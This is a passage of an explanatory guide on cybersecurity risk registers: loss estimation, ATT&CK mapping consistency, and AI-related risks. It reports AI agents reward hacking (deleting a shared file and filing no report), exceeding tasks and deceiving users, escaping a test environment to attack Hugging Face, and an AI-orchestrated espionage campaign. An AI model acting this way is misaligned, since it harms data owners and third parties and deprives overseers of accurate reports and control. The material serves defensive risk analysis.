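That may be right about the total, but a direct guess of $60,000 doesn't show what approval would change, and the company has to decide whether to pay for approval. It could ask for both a direct guess and a step-by-step estimate. If the head of IT operations guesses $10,000 a year and the steps give $60,000, at least one figure is wrong, and finding out why they differ is likely to improve the entry.

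### Colour grids and averaged scores

Most people have probably seen risk scored on a coloured grid, with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. Someone picks a level for each, and the square where they meet gives the exposure. A grid is quick, needs no data and works for harm that is hard to price, such as reputational damage. It may be the only practical method for a company's first pass over a hundred scenarios.

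A grid is less useful for deciding whether to spend money. Approval cuts entry 15's expected loss by 90%, which might move the entry from red to yellow, but a response that cut the loss by 60% might do the same. Grids also handle frequency badly. NIST points out that a moderate loss every week can add up to more than a rare disaster, but a team can easily rate the disaster higher because its impact is more memorable.

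Putting numbers on the grid doesn't necessarily help. In the sample register from Quinn and colleagues, a stolen reception-desk computer has a likelihood of 0.75 and an impact of 0.1, for an exposure of 7.5%. Ransomware has 0.9 for both and an exposure of 80%. The impact of 0.9 is a position on a scale, so multiplying it by a probability gives another position on a scale, not an 80% chance that something will happen. The results can rank risks within one register, but they can't be added up or compared with the cost of a control.

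OWASP's risk rating method is more structured, with sixteen factors that a team scores from 0 to 9. The likelihood score averages eight of them, including the attacker's skill and motive and how easy the weakness is to find and exploit. The impact score averages the other eight, including loss of confidentiality, financial damage and harm to privacy. *Mapping LLM Security Landscapes* (Pankajakshan, Biswal and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to systems built on language models. It rates the risks separately for people who fine-tune models, people who build applications on a rented model, and end users. Separate ratings are sensible because a company that rents its model can do little about poisoned training data.

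The list of factors is a good prompt for discussion, but the averaging is a problem. Suppose approval reduces "ease of exploit" from 8 to 1 and leaves the other seven likelihood factors unchanged. The average falls by only 7/8 of a point on a scale of nine, yet the same change prevents nine out of ten losses under the figures for entry 15. The method allows a team to give some factors more weight, which would reduce the mismatch, but someone then has to justify the weights.

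### Frequencies and simulated losses

A company can measure some of entry 15's inputs. It may be able to count incoming hostile messages in its mail logs, and it can test the 10% figure by sending the assistant harmless injections. If the assistant followed 20 out of 200, the true rate would probably lie between about 6% and 15%, and the annual loss between $36,000 and $90,000. These ranges hold only if the test messages resemble what attackers send.

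Public incident data is a weaker source for this purpose. A list of reported attacks doesn't count the companies that nobody attacked, so it can't give a rate per company. A company's own year without incidents is also poor evidence of safety. For example, if the assistant ignored all 100 test messages, it could still be following as many as 3% of such messages.

Where data is missing, the company can use ranges. Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a widely used method, expresses risk as the frequency and size of losses. Its open standard distinguishes the *threat event frequency* (the 40 messages in entry 15) from the *loss event frequency* (the 1.2 losses).

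To get a range for the cost of each loss, an analyst can ask an expert for an optimistic, a most likely and a pessimistic figure. NIST gives a formula that counts the most likely one four times:

Expected value = (optimistic + 4 × most likely + pessimistic) / 6

Invented estimates of $10,000, $40,000 and $130,000 give an expected cost of $50,000, which is the figure in the register. The expected cost is higher than the most likely one because a leak can cost far more than usual but can't cost less than zero.

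The same formula needs some care when copied from NIST's phishing example, because the example's 68% range doesn't match its standard deviation. The three estimates are $35,000, $50,000 and $80,000, which give an expected value of $52,500. NIST calculates the standard deviation as one-sixth of the gap between the highest and lowest, or $7,500. That gives a 68% range of $45,000 to $60,000, but NIST lists $39,000 to $66,000, which would require a standard deviation of $13,500.

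A Monte Carlo simulation then draws a value from each range, calculates the year's loss and repeats this many thousands of times to produce a distribution of possible annual losses. Quinn and colleagues show one as a *loss exceedance curve*, which gives the chance of losing at least a certain amount. In their example, an organisation has about a 38% chance of losing $5 million or more in a year.

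Entry 15 is simple enough to do without a simulation if every loss costs exactly $50,000 and losses are independent:

| Loss in one year | Chance without approval | Chance with approval |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 or more | 70% | 11% |
| $100,000 or more | 34% | 0.7% |
| $150,000 or more | 12% | 0.03% |

This is more useful to a finance director than the average, because a company that could absorb one leak a year but not three can see how approval affects the chance of having three or more.

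The independence assumption probably makes those bad years look too rare. An attacker who finds wording that works on the assistant will send it again, and the assistant will probably follow it again. Losses could then come in clusters, with several quiet years followed by one with six, even if the average stayed at 1.2 a year. A simulation can include this clustering, but only if someone adds it.

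Simulation also can't correct poor estimates. Murray and colleagues asked nine cybersecurity experts about one of their scenarios, a ransomware attack on a small company. The experts disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage, than about the probability of success at each step. One gave an estimate three times lower than the no-AI baseline, perhaps without noticing the baseline. Murray and colleagues also had a language model play five different experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but some of its quantities were up to 70% lower. The human experts' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times the model's.

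For entry 15, this suggests putting the most effort into the 40 and the $50,000. People also tend to fill in these figures with a plausible guess and not examine them further. NIST recommends comparing old estimates with what happened, which would at least show the company whose guesses to trust.

### What changes when attackers use AI

AI can change all four factors that Murray and colleagues use in the calculation: the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage. They describe the effects as more attacks, more successful attacks, and attacks on larger or better-defended victims than the attacker could otherwise manage.

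In seven of Murray and colleagues' nine scenarios, the AI systems of autumn 2025 increased the estimated risk. No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios. AI helped most with Initial Access, Execution and Impact, three of the fourteen tactics ATT&CK had at the time. The estimated risk was much higher still when they modelled an AI that could solve every task in the two hacking benchmarks they used. Models have improved a lot since then, so that case is probably the better guide to attackers today. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, so a company shouldn't copy a multiplier from them into its register.

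It can use the same factors with its own figures. Suppose that attackers start using a model to write and test their injections. Twice as many hostile messages arrive, and the assistant follows 20% of them instead of 10%:

80 × 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.60 = 4.8 losses a year, or $240,000

Two factors doubled, so the loss is four times as high. With approval in place, the loss would be $24,000. If the entry read only "AI increases the likelihood", the owner couldn't tell what approval is now worth.

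Entry 15 has no separate factor for speed, but an attack's speed affects the share of attacks that nobody notices in time. Suppose entry 14 has a weekly review of login records that always recognises an intruder. The chance that a review falls during an attack is the attack's length divided by seven days, up to a maximum of 100%. A three-week attack will always be noticed. If an AI agent shortens the attack to half a day, a review will fall during it only 7% of the time, so the share that goes unnoticed rises from zero to 93%. Daily reviews would reduce that share to 50%.

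For the email assistant, faster attacks make little difference because it can already send an invoice in seconds. Any useful check has to happen before the assistant sends the message.

The age of the baseline data can also cause double counting. Murray and colleagues estimate what AI adds to a baseline without useful AI, so they deliberately use older data for that baseline. If a company takes the 40 messages from this year's mail logs, the figure already includes attackers who used AI, and adding an increase for AI would count them twice. The evidence column should therefore give the period that the data covers.

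### ARiES: adding instead of multiplying

ARiES, the AI Risk Enablement Score, is the 0-to-100 score that Anthropic gave the 832 banned accounts. It looks like something a company could put in its exposure column, but Anthropic designed it to help investigators decide which cases of misuse deserve attention. Guru and colleagues calculate it as the sum of three components:

| Component | Points | What it covers |
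|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | How clear the user's intent is, the user's skill, other intelligence about the user, and attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model could enable the harm, and how risky the interface is |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences of the model's involvement |

In ARiES, "vulnerability" mainly means the model's ability to help the attacker, whereas in a register it would mean a weakness in the company's own systems, such as the assistant's permission to send mail. A high score in ARiES therefore doesn't indicate whether a particular company's defences would hold.

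The traditional formula multiplies threat, vulnerability and impact. Guru and colleagues chose addition because a single zero makes a product zero, and they give two cases where that would be a mistake. In one, an inexperienced user with no malicious intent experiments with a programming agent and accidentally produces a working exploit that can spread by itself. In the other, a user has working malware but no known victim.

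Suppose that the accidental exploit scores 0 for threat, 0.9 for vulnerability and 0.8 for impact, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

Product: 0 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0

Equal-weight average: (0 + 0.9 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.57

With ARiES's own weights, the score would be 0 + 31.5 + 24, or 55.5 out of 100. The sum puts this case near the middle of the list, whereas multiplying the components would give it a score of zero, and an investigator working down the list would never reach it.

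Addition is better for ranking misuse, mainly because a zero often means that the investigators don't know the value. The malware's author, for example, may find a victim next week. Anthropic could keep multiplying and replace each unknown with a small number, but the ranking would then depend heavily on the number it picked. If it gave the accidental exploit 0.1 for threat, the product would be 0.07, below the 0.09 for an unremarkable account with 0.45 for every factor. The average would put the exploit ahead, at 0.60 against 0.45.

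To calculate expected loss, the company should multiply the three percentages, not average them. If it removes the assistant's ability to send anything out, the 50% in entry 15 becomes zero, and multiplying correctly gives zero loss by this route. Averaging would give (10% + 0% + 60%) / 3, or about 23%, which for 40 messages means more than nine leaks a year.

Multiplication requires the company to distinguish "impossible" from "unknown". If nobody knows whether the assistant can send data through a web link, the right input is a wide range, perhaps 0% to 40%, with a note to find out. Entering zero would remove the risk from the register just because nobody had run a test.

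An ARiES score also has no unit, so a case that scores 80 isn't twice as costly as one that scores 40, and the scores of ten cases don't add up to a total loss. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed. GTG-1002's score of 100 shows how seriously Anthropic took that campaign, but a bank couldn't use it to estimate what a similar attack would cost.

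A company might still use an additive score early on, to choose which scenarios to analyze. If it has 200 draft scenarios and time to estimate losses for only 20, it has to choose the 20 while most of the facts are missing. A rough additive score would keep a scenario under consideration even if one component were blank. The company can then estimate frequencies and costs for the 20 it chooses and leave the additive score out of the exposure column.

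## Risks that the catalogues do not capture

A company that builds its register by working through ATT&CK and ATLAS will miss some AI risks altogether, such as an agent that deletes the wrong files. Other risks have technique numbers, but the numbers don't show what makes those risks serious. For example, the GTG-1002 espionage campaign looks quite ordinary as a list of techniques, which doesn't show that an AI agent did most of the work.

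### What the agent did in the GTG-1002 campaign

GTG-1002's operators chose the targets and left most of the rest to Claude Code, which Anthropic estimates did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The group's own software assigned small tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, to separate Claude agents. It also recorded their progress, so an operation could stop and resume over several days. The operators posed as employees of security firms running defensive tests.

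People stepped in at a few points to approve the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them, the use of stolen passwords to reach more systems, and the final choice of data to take. In one of Anthropic's examples, the agent took one to four hours to find a weakness, write an exploit and explore the network behind it, while the operator took two to ten minutes to review the results and approve the attack. At that rate, thirty targets would need 30 to 120 hours of agent work, much of which could run in parallel, but only one to five hours of the operator's time.

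Anthropic confirmed only a handful of break-ins among the campaign's roughly thirty targets. Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that didn't work, so the operators had to check its claims. Most of the tools were ordinary open-source programs for testing network security.

Nearly all the public evidence about the campaign comes from Anthropic. Security researchers criticised the company's report when it came out because it lacked technical indicators, such as the attackers' server addresses, that other companies could look for in their own logs. Anthropic also doesn't name the victims. MITRE's entry for the campaign follows Anthropic's account, so it isn't independent confirmation.

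The 80% to 90% figure is also hard to interpret. Anthropic bases it on the pace, number and pattern of requests but doesn't define a unit of work. In the two examples that include timings, the operator accounted for only about 3% to 5% of the time. These doubts apply more to the degree of autonomy than to the basic facts, since Anthropic could see what its own product was doing. For a register, "semi-autonomous" is a fair description because people still approved the important steps.

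Attackers may need those approvals less today. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, which tested whether the models could, by themselves, find and exploit a route into Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. Researchers switched off the models' cyber safeguards for the test. GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12 runs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every one. An attacker using the public version would still have to get past the safeguards.

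### What a list of techniques leaves out

The GTG-1002 campaign used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, much like dozens of medium-risk accounts, so the list of techniques can't explain its maximum risk score. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to orchestration, the way the agent chose, ordered and carried out the steps.

Two attacks can have identical lists of ATT&CK techniques but differ in speed and scale. For example, two attackers might both scan for vulnerabilities (T1595.002), exploit a public website (T1190), find passwords in files (T1552.001), log in with them (T1078) and copy a database (T1213.006). One is a person who spends three weeks on a single company, while the other uses an agent to attack thirty companies in an afternoon, trying every password on every system and changing course whenever something fails.

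A defence that is fast enough to stop a human attacker may be too slow to stop an AI agent, as with the weekly login review in entry 14. Blocking one stolen account would probably delay a person, but an agent may already have tested several others. The order of the steps also matters, because an attacker who finds an administrator's password first can skip many of the steps the company expects to detect.

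MITRE mentions the agent's autonomy only in the notes of its entry for the campaign. Under Automated Collection (T1119), for example, MITRE writes that Claude Code collected and processed data "without human direction".

### Should ATT&CK have a category for orchestration?

Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add "cross-cutting categories" for the agentic, autonomous and decision-making behaviour that links techniques together. They give three examples of behaviour that had no ID: running a whole attack autonomously, deciding in real time where to go next, and executing an attack without human intervention. Such a category would let investigators search for and compare orchestrated campaigns, which is difficult when the information is scattered through notes.

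MITRE would need a definition that distinguishes AI agents from older malware. Whether the software chooses its next step based on what it has just found is probably a more useful criterion than autonomy. Self-spreading worms have attacked computers without human direction for decades, while GTG-1002's agent regularly stopped for approval.

One objection is that defenders usually can't observe that choice. Anthropic could read the instructions to Claude, but a victim sees only a scan, a login and a copied database. Very fast activity is a clue, but ordinary scanning tools are also fast. The objection isn't decisive, because ATT&CK already includes preparation that victims rarely see, such as obtaining access to an AI model. GTG-1002 also meets MITRE's usual standard for a new entry, because it was a real operation.

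Opponents can also argue that the steps stay the same whether a person or an AI chooses them, as the government alerts on AI-assisted attacks suggest. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) reports the same pattern in research from around the time of the Black Hat security conference in August. Every observation in Anthropic's study of banned accounts also fitted an existing ATT&CK category. That fit is weaker evidence than it seems, because matching account summaries to ATT&CK works well for finding listed steps but poorly for finding whatever connects them.

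A better argument against a new number is that it might not help anyone choose a defence. The advice for "orchestration" would mostly repeat the advice for its component techniques and add that the company should respond faster. *Stop asking whether AI can run an entire attack* (DeBolt, 2026), a sponsored article by the president of the threat-intelligence company Intel 471, suggests asking where AI changes an intrusion's cost, speed or scale. A register can record speed as, for example, the number of hours between the first login and the theft. The owner can then compare that figure with the company's response time, which an "orchestrated" label wouldn't allow.

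So a company doesn't need to wait for MITRE to add a category. A shared category would be more useful to researchers who compare hundreds of campaigns, because they can't rely on every company recording speed and autonomy in the same way.

In June 2026, Anthropic was discussing possible changes with MITRE. MITRE's release notes for ATT&CK version 20 list no new type of entry that cuts across tactics, and their summary doesn't mention orchestration. A team that wants an ID for orchestration should check the nine new Enterprise entries before creating its own.

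### Damage without an attacker

Suppose the company adds entry 17 for the agent that deletes the only copy of the customer database while tidying storage. The agent might have made an honest mistake about which copy was current. It might have gone beyond its task by deleting files in an unrelated folder. Or it might have cheated by deleting the largest file because that was the quickest way to reduce storage use to 80%, as it had been told to do.

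*Reward hacking* is the usual name for this kind of cheating, in which an agent satisfies a check without properly doing the job. The response depends on whether the agent made a mistake or cheated. Better file labels could prevent the mistake but wouldn't stop the cheating, since an agent that only has to reach 80% can get there by deleting a clearly labelled file. The company would also have to check that the important files are still there.

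In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the average share of runs with cheating across 25 scenarios for 20 models. The scenarios use 11 environments, and the testers repeated each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one case, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

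These are some of the results, including figures from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026):

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
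| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The company can measure this risk more directly than many of the attacks in its register, even though it has no technique number. Suppose that its agent does 1,000 clean-up jobs a year, that 5% of them offer a tempting shortcut, and that one shortcut in ten destroys something the company can't restore. If the agent takes these shortcuts as often as it cheats in Gray Swan's tests, Gemini 4 Neon would cause 0.4 losses a year:

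1,000 × 0.05 × 0.08 × 0.10 = 0.4

With GPT-6.2 Astra the result would be 0.04, and with Gemini 3.8 Flash about 3.1. Changing the model can therefore be a better response than many of the defences that D3FEND does list. The company should still test the model on its own tasks, because an agent's cheating rate depends heavily on the task and on how testers look for cheating. AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the AI monitor that reviews the logs can miss cases.

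Telling an agent not to cheat reduces cheating but does not reliably prevent it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises with three different prompts. Under the ordinary prompt, 37.1% of successful attempts involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. The strictest prompt, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating would mean failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%.

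Four models cheated more when Kouremetis told them not to. The study's 1,518 runs work out at one attempt per model, exercise and prompt, so each model had only 23 attempts under each prompt, and a few unlucky runs could produce such a reversal. The overall reduction in cheating is much better supported. For entry 17, a clear instruction not to cheat is worth adding because it takes almost no effort, but the company shouldn't count it as the main defence.

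Agents working together can also learn from each other to cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six models and about 20,000 agents. When agents saw that a teammate's cheat had passed, 94% cheated too. Most copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

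If the company's agents share a record of their work, one bad shortcut could lead to many losses in the same week, and the average of 0.4 a year does not show this clustering. Vaid's results also suggest removing a rejected cheat from the shared record, because other agents can still copy it if it is only marked as wrong.

### What the incident lists show

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad* has 3,607 reports from users, including 622 of destructive actions and 237 of unauthorised access. An AI classifier rated 3.4% of the reports as severe and another 17.1% as significant. Nobody has verified the reports, and people are more likely to post about an agent that wiped their files than about one that worked properly, so the reports can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen. They are more useful as a source of scenarios for a team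 that has trouble imagining how an agent might fail.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from the evaluation organisation METR, is smaller and more carefully selected. It covers 44 incidents in which an agent deliberately acted against its user's intentions. In 25 of them, the agent exceeded its task and deceived the user to some degree. No agent managed to disable a monitor or erase the evidence from its logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case.

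This is a good reason to keep agents' logs and review them. It is weaker evidence that monitoring will always work, because an agent that defeated its monitors would be much less likely to appear on the list. METR can't rule out worse incidents that companies missed or didn't report.

Sometimes an agent with no malicious instructions attacks another organisation. According to InternetUA, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) cites this as one of several recent cases in which AI systems told only to complete an evaluation carried out unsanctioned attacks.

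Hugging Face and OpenAI would need to record such an event differently. For Hugging Face, it was an intrusion, and the ordinary ATT&CK IDs lead to relevant defences whether or not anybody intended the attack. For OpenAI, its own agents had exceeded their task, so its entry would need to focus on how the test environment limited them. The techniques they used on Hugging Face would be a secondary detail.

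### Treating the agent as an insider

A common suggestion is to treat an AI agent like an employee who might misuse their access. Tenable's *Cybersecurity Snapshot* summarises a McKinsey playbook that calls agentic AI a "digital insider". This approach is appealing because an agent, like an employee, works with valid accounts and legitimate permissions, and most companies already have some defences against insiders.

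The usual measures transfer unevenly:

| Measure against insiders | How well it works for entry 17 |
|---|---|
| Give people only the access they need | Very well; the company can even change an agent's permissions for each job |
| Require a second person to approve risky actions | Well, if the approver can see what the agent will delete |
| Check people's background before hiring them | Partly; the company can test a model, but has to repeat the tests when the model changes |
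| Look for unusual hours or large transfers | Poorly at first; an agent may normally work all night and handle thousands of files |
| Discipline offenders to deter others | Poorly; agents in Vaid's experiments often copied rejected cheats |

Comparing AI agents to employees also understates how similar agents are to each other. Employees have different habits, so one person's carelessness doesn't make the others careless, but copies of a model with the same instructions may all make the same mistake. Having one copy approve another's work is therefore a much weaker check than having a second employee do it.

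The insider comparison helps identify defences, but it is a poor reason to add an ATT&CK technique ID, because listing Data Destruction (T1485) would still imply an intruder.

The technique column for entry 17 should contain "None: no attacker". The entry can still list OWASP's "excessive agency" as the weakness and NIST SP 800-53 controls as the response, especially Least Privilege (AC-6) and System Backup (CP-9). A backup that the agent can't reach is probably the most valuable of these, since it works against mistakes, overreach and cheating.

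### Fraud against customers

In entry 18, a criminal phones the company's customers, uses AI to imitate their account manager's voice and asks them to pay the next invoice into a new bank account. The criminal may never access the company's network, and there is no login to block or attachment to scan. The customer loses the money first, but the company may later have to refund customers, deal with legal claims or replace lost business.

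ATT&CK's Audio-Visual Content (T1683.002) covers the fake voice, but much of the fraud happens between the caller, the customer and the bank. *FIST* (2025), a proposal for describing fraud incidents, calls existing frameworks, including ATT&CK, insufficient for the social engineering and multi-stage tactics of real fraud. FS-ISAC, through which financial firms share threat information, classifies deepfake risks for executives in *Deepfakes in the Financial Sector*. The classification includes impersonation of customers, employees, public officials and company leaders, so a team could use it to look for variants of entry 18.

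In April 2026, MITRE released a more detailed alternative, the Fight Fraud Framework (F3). According to MITRE (2026), fraud cost banks $13.7 billion in 2024. Cybersecurity and fraud analysts developed F3 together from real incidents because each group often sees only part of the same crime (MITRE, 2026). The contributors include Citigroup, JPMorganChase and Lloyds Banking.

F3 has seven tactics, according to PT Security's *MITRE Introduces the Fight Fraud Framework* (2026). Five share their names with ATT&CK tactics, while Positioning and Monetization are specific to fraud. Monetization is particularly useful for entry 18 because it directs attention to the payment. The company could agree with its customers that it will never change bank details by phone, or ask them to confirm any change through a number they already have.

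F3 won't cover every such case. MITRE limits it to fraud over "cyber channels" and starts with fraud that banks experience, so a simple phone call to a manufacturer's customer may fall outside its scope, even if the caller's voice is synthetic. The manufacturer can use F3's tactics to think through the scenario, but it should describe the call and the payment in words even when it finds a matching technique.

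### Weaknesses that nobody has exploited

ATT&CK is also of limited help when researchers find a weakness before attackers do. ATLAS, NIST AI 100-2 and the OWASP lists include such weaknesses. A team can use these entries if the evidence column makes clear that the attack has so far happened only in a test.

Unknown weaknesses are harder to enter in a risk register. The Zero Energy network in AISI's test had passed a security design review but still contained a route that GPT-6.2 Astra could exploit, and its designers couldn't have listed that route in advance. A company in the same position could write an entry for the loss, such as an intruder reaching the customer database through any public system, and estimate its frequency from regular tests. The response would be barriers that help whatever route the intruder takes, such as separate networks and limited access to the database.

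This approach has a long history in other safety-critical industries. Ee, O'Brien and colleagues (2023), in *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks*, a review from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, apply it to AI under the name "defense in depth". They compare three ways to organise the work:

| Approach | Starting point | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Safety activities that every organisation needs | Hard to set priorities and check which threats it covers |
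| Lifecycle | Each stage of building and running an AI system | Can miss activities that span several stages |
| Threat-based | Methods that attackers use | Deals only with adversaries |

ATT&CK and ATLAS are threat-based. Ee and colleagues recommended starting with the functional approach and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide to managing AI risks, because it was the most developed at the time. They also wanted MITRE or an industry group to expand ATLAS and build a catalogue of ways people misuse AI against others.

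MITRE has since done part of this by adding material on AI agents, attackers' use of AI and fraud. The limitation in the last row of the table remains, so the company will need another source for entry 17 however many attacks MITRE adds.

The MIT AI Risk Repository, a public database that classifies risks from many published lists by cause and subject, suits this purpose. Three of its labels record whether a human or an AI caused the harm, whether the act was intentional, and whether the harm arose before or after deployment. In entry 17, a mistaken deletion would be an unintentional act by an AI after deployment, while cheating fits the label for intentional acts better. The repository therefore separates two cases that need different responses.

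The repository also covers fraud, privacy, discrimination and wider social harms that a security team might not consider. Its categories are too broad to replace technique numbers, and a team could easily copy hundreds of risks into its register without being able to act on most of them. It works better as a prompt at the annual review, where the team goes through the categories and writes a scenario only for risks that could cause the company or its customers a specific loss.

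## How consistent mappings are and how they age

Even when ATT&CK covers an attack well, two competent people may map it to different technique IDs, and MITRE may later retire the IDs they chose. Both problems affect any figure a company counts by technique, including those in charts for the board and the share of techniques it says it can detect.

### One passage, two mappings

Suppose the fake invoice in entry 16 gets through, and the company's incident report contains this passage:

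> An accountant opened the invoice. Its macro started PowerShell, which downloaded a second program. By the next morning, customer records had left the network.

One analyst might record only what the passage states, while another fills in what probably happened:

| Event | Literal mapping | Fuller mapping |
|---|---|---|
| The invoice arrives (not stated) | None | T1566.001, Spearphishing Attachment |
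| The accountant opens it | T1204, User Execution | T1204.002, Malicious File |
| The macro starts PowerShell | T1059, Command and Scripting Interpreter | T1059.005, Visual Basic, and T1059.001, PowerShell |
| PowerShell downloads a program | T1105, Ingress Tool Transfer | T1105, Ingress Tool Transfer |
| Customer records leave the network | None | T1041, Exfiltration Over C2 Channel |

The two mappings contain eight different IDs between them and share only T1105. If each sub-technique is replaced with its parent technique, the analysts agree on three techniques out of five, so some of their disagreement is only about sub-techniques.

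The rest depends on inference. T1566.001 is a safe guess if the company knows the invoice came by email. T1041 is riskier, because the passage shows that the attacker got the data out but not how. The records may have left through the connection used to control the malicious program, which is T1041, or through an ordinary file-sharing site. The company would need different defences for each.

For *CTI2TTP* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), trained analysts mapped 150 public threat reports. They disagreed most often about sentences that described two actions, only implied a technique, or indicated the tactic but not the technique.

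Analysts can also disagree about the attacker's goal when they see the same event. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues) compared the detection rules of three commercial security products in October 2022. Elastic and Splunk had almost identical rules for suspicious use of nslookup, a tool for looking up internet addresses. Elastic labelled its rule T1071, under Command and Control, while Splunk chose T1048, under Exfiltration. An investigator using Elastic's product might therefore conclude that someone was controlling the machine, and one using Splunk's that someone was stealing data from it.

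### How often people agree

Most techniques don't apply to most sentences, so two analysts who label almost nothing will agree nearly all the time. Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If two analysts agree on 95% of their decisions and chance alone would produce 90% agreement, kappa is 0.05 / 0.10, or 0.5.

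Cheng and colleagues' analysts reached an agreement score of 0.76 across 125 techniques. This is probably near the upper end of what a company could expect, because the analysts had passed a qualification test, worked from a 20-page guide and ignored sub-techniques. In *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports*, Ryan, Noor and colleagues (2026) reached 0.68 for 2,076 sentences and 114 techniques, also without sub-techniques. They reached this score only after relabelling 981 sentences with low agreement, and 49 techniques still missed their target of 0.7.

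People don't seem to agree much more when they check someone else's mapping. In *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities* (2026), two researchers judged whether existing ATT&CK labels in 25 reports were correct. Their weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near-agreement, was 0.67.

Annotators can disagree a lot about a single document even when average agreement is good. *CTI-HAL* (2025) describes two annotators who mapped a report on APT29, a Russian espionage group. One made 22 annotations and the other 19. They had 11 in common and agreed on 8 of those, or 8 of the 30 distinct annotations. By the study's measure, this still counts as "substantial" agreement.

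Security companies agree much less on technique labels. Virkud and colleagues found 37 threats, such as particular malicious programs or software flaws, that at least two of the three products had rules for. The products agreed on 37 of the 296 technique labels (12.5%) and had no label in common for 19 of the threats.

Some of this variation is legitimate, since one company may detect how a program arrives and another what it does afterwards. But the companies also label the same behaviour differently. For one Linux flaw that gives an attacker higher permissions, Carbon Black chose Abuse Elevation Control Mechanism (T1548), while Splunk chose Exploitation for Privilege Escalation (T1068), and both fit. A MITRE employee told the researchers that such variety might even be good. That view is reasonable for an investigator reading one alert, but less so for a company that counts techniques across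 several products.

A page of mapping rules would probably remove much of the disagreement within one register. The company could use a sub-technique only when the evidence identifies it, mark inferred techniques as inferred, and record only the tactic when the method is unknown. For the stolen records, it would enter TA0010 (Exfiltration) and leave the technique blank. Two people could then map the same ten entries separately and add a rule wherever they differ.

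### Precision and recall

Tools that map reports automatically are usually scored on *precision*, the share of the tool's answers that are correct, and *recall*, the share of the correct answers that the tool finds.

Suppose a tool reads the passage about the invoice and returns T1204, T1059, T1105 and T1027 (Obfuscated Files or Information). The fuller mapping, without sub-techniques, has five techniques, and the tool found three of them:

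Precision = 3 / 4 = 75%

Recall = 3 / 5 = 60%

If the literal mapping is the answer key instead, precision stays at 75% but recall rises to 100%. The tool hasn't changed, so any accuracy figure depends partly on how much the annotators were willing to infer.

Researchers often combine precision and recall into F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). F1 here is 67% with the fuller key and 86% with the literal one.

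### How accurate automatic mapping is

*SoK* (Büchel, Paladini and colleagues, 2025) tested existing tools under the same conditions and found a performance limit that none exceeded. Older language-processing methods did better than generative models in realistic settings. *Beyond Single Reports* (Haque, Hamer and colleagues, 2026) reran 29 of the methods on 90 reports about the SolarWinds, XZ Utils and Log4j attacks, combining the results from all the reports on each attack. The median F1 for language models rose from 48% in the earlier tests to 60%, while the median for trained text classifiers fell from 59% to 42%.

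These are some of the results for language models:

| Study | Material | System | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ryan and colleagues | 2,076 sentences, 114 techniques | DeepSeek-V2.5 | 21% | 23% |
| Ryan and colleagues | Same | Llama 3.1 70B, with ATT&CK definitions supplied | 27% | 41% |
| Haque and colleagues | 90 reports, 82 techniques | Median of eight methods using Llama 3.1 8B | 72% | 57% |
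| Cheng and colleagues | 150 reports, 125 techniques | GPT-4o, one prompt | 70% | 51% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Same | GPT-4o, four-step procedure | 82% | 96% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Same | Claude Sonnet 4.6, four-step procedure | 65% | 80% |

Ryan and colleagues' figures are so low partly because they scored every sentence separately. A tool that maps a whole report has to find each technique only once, and it has several chances if the report mentions the technique more than once. The researchers also used compressed versions of open-weight models. The strongest models available today, none of which is in the table, may well do better.

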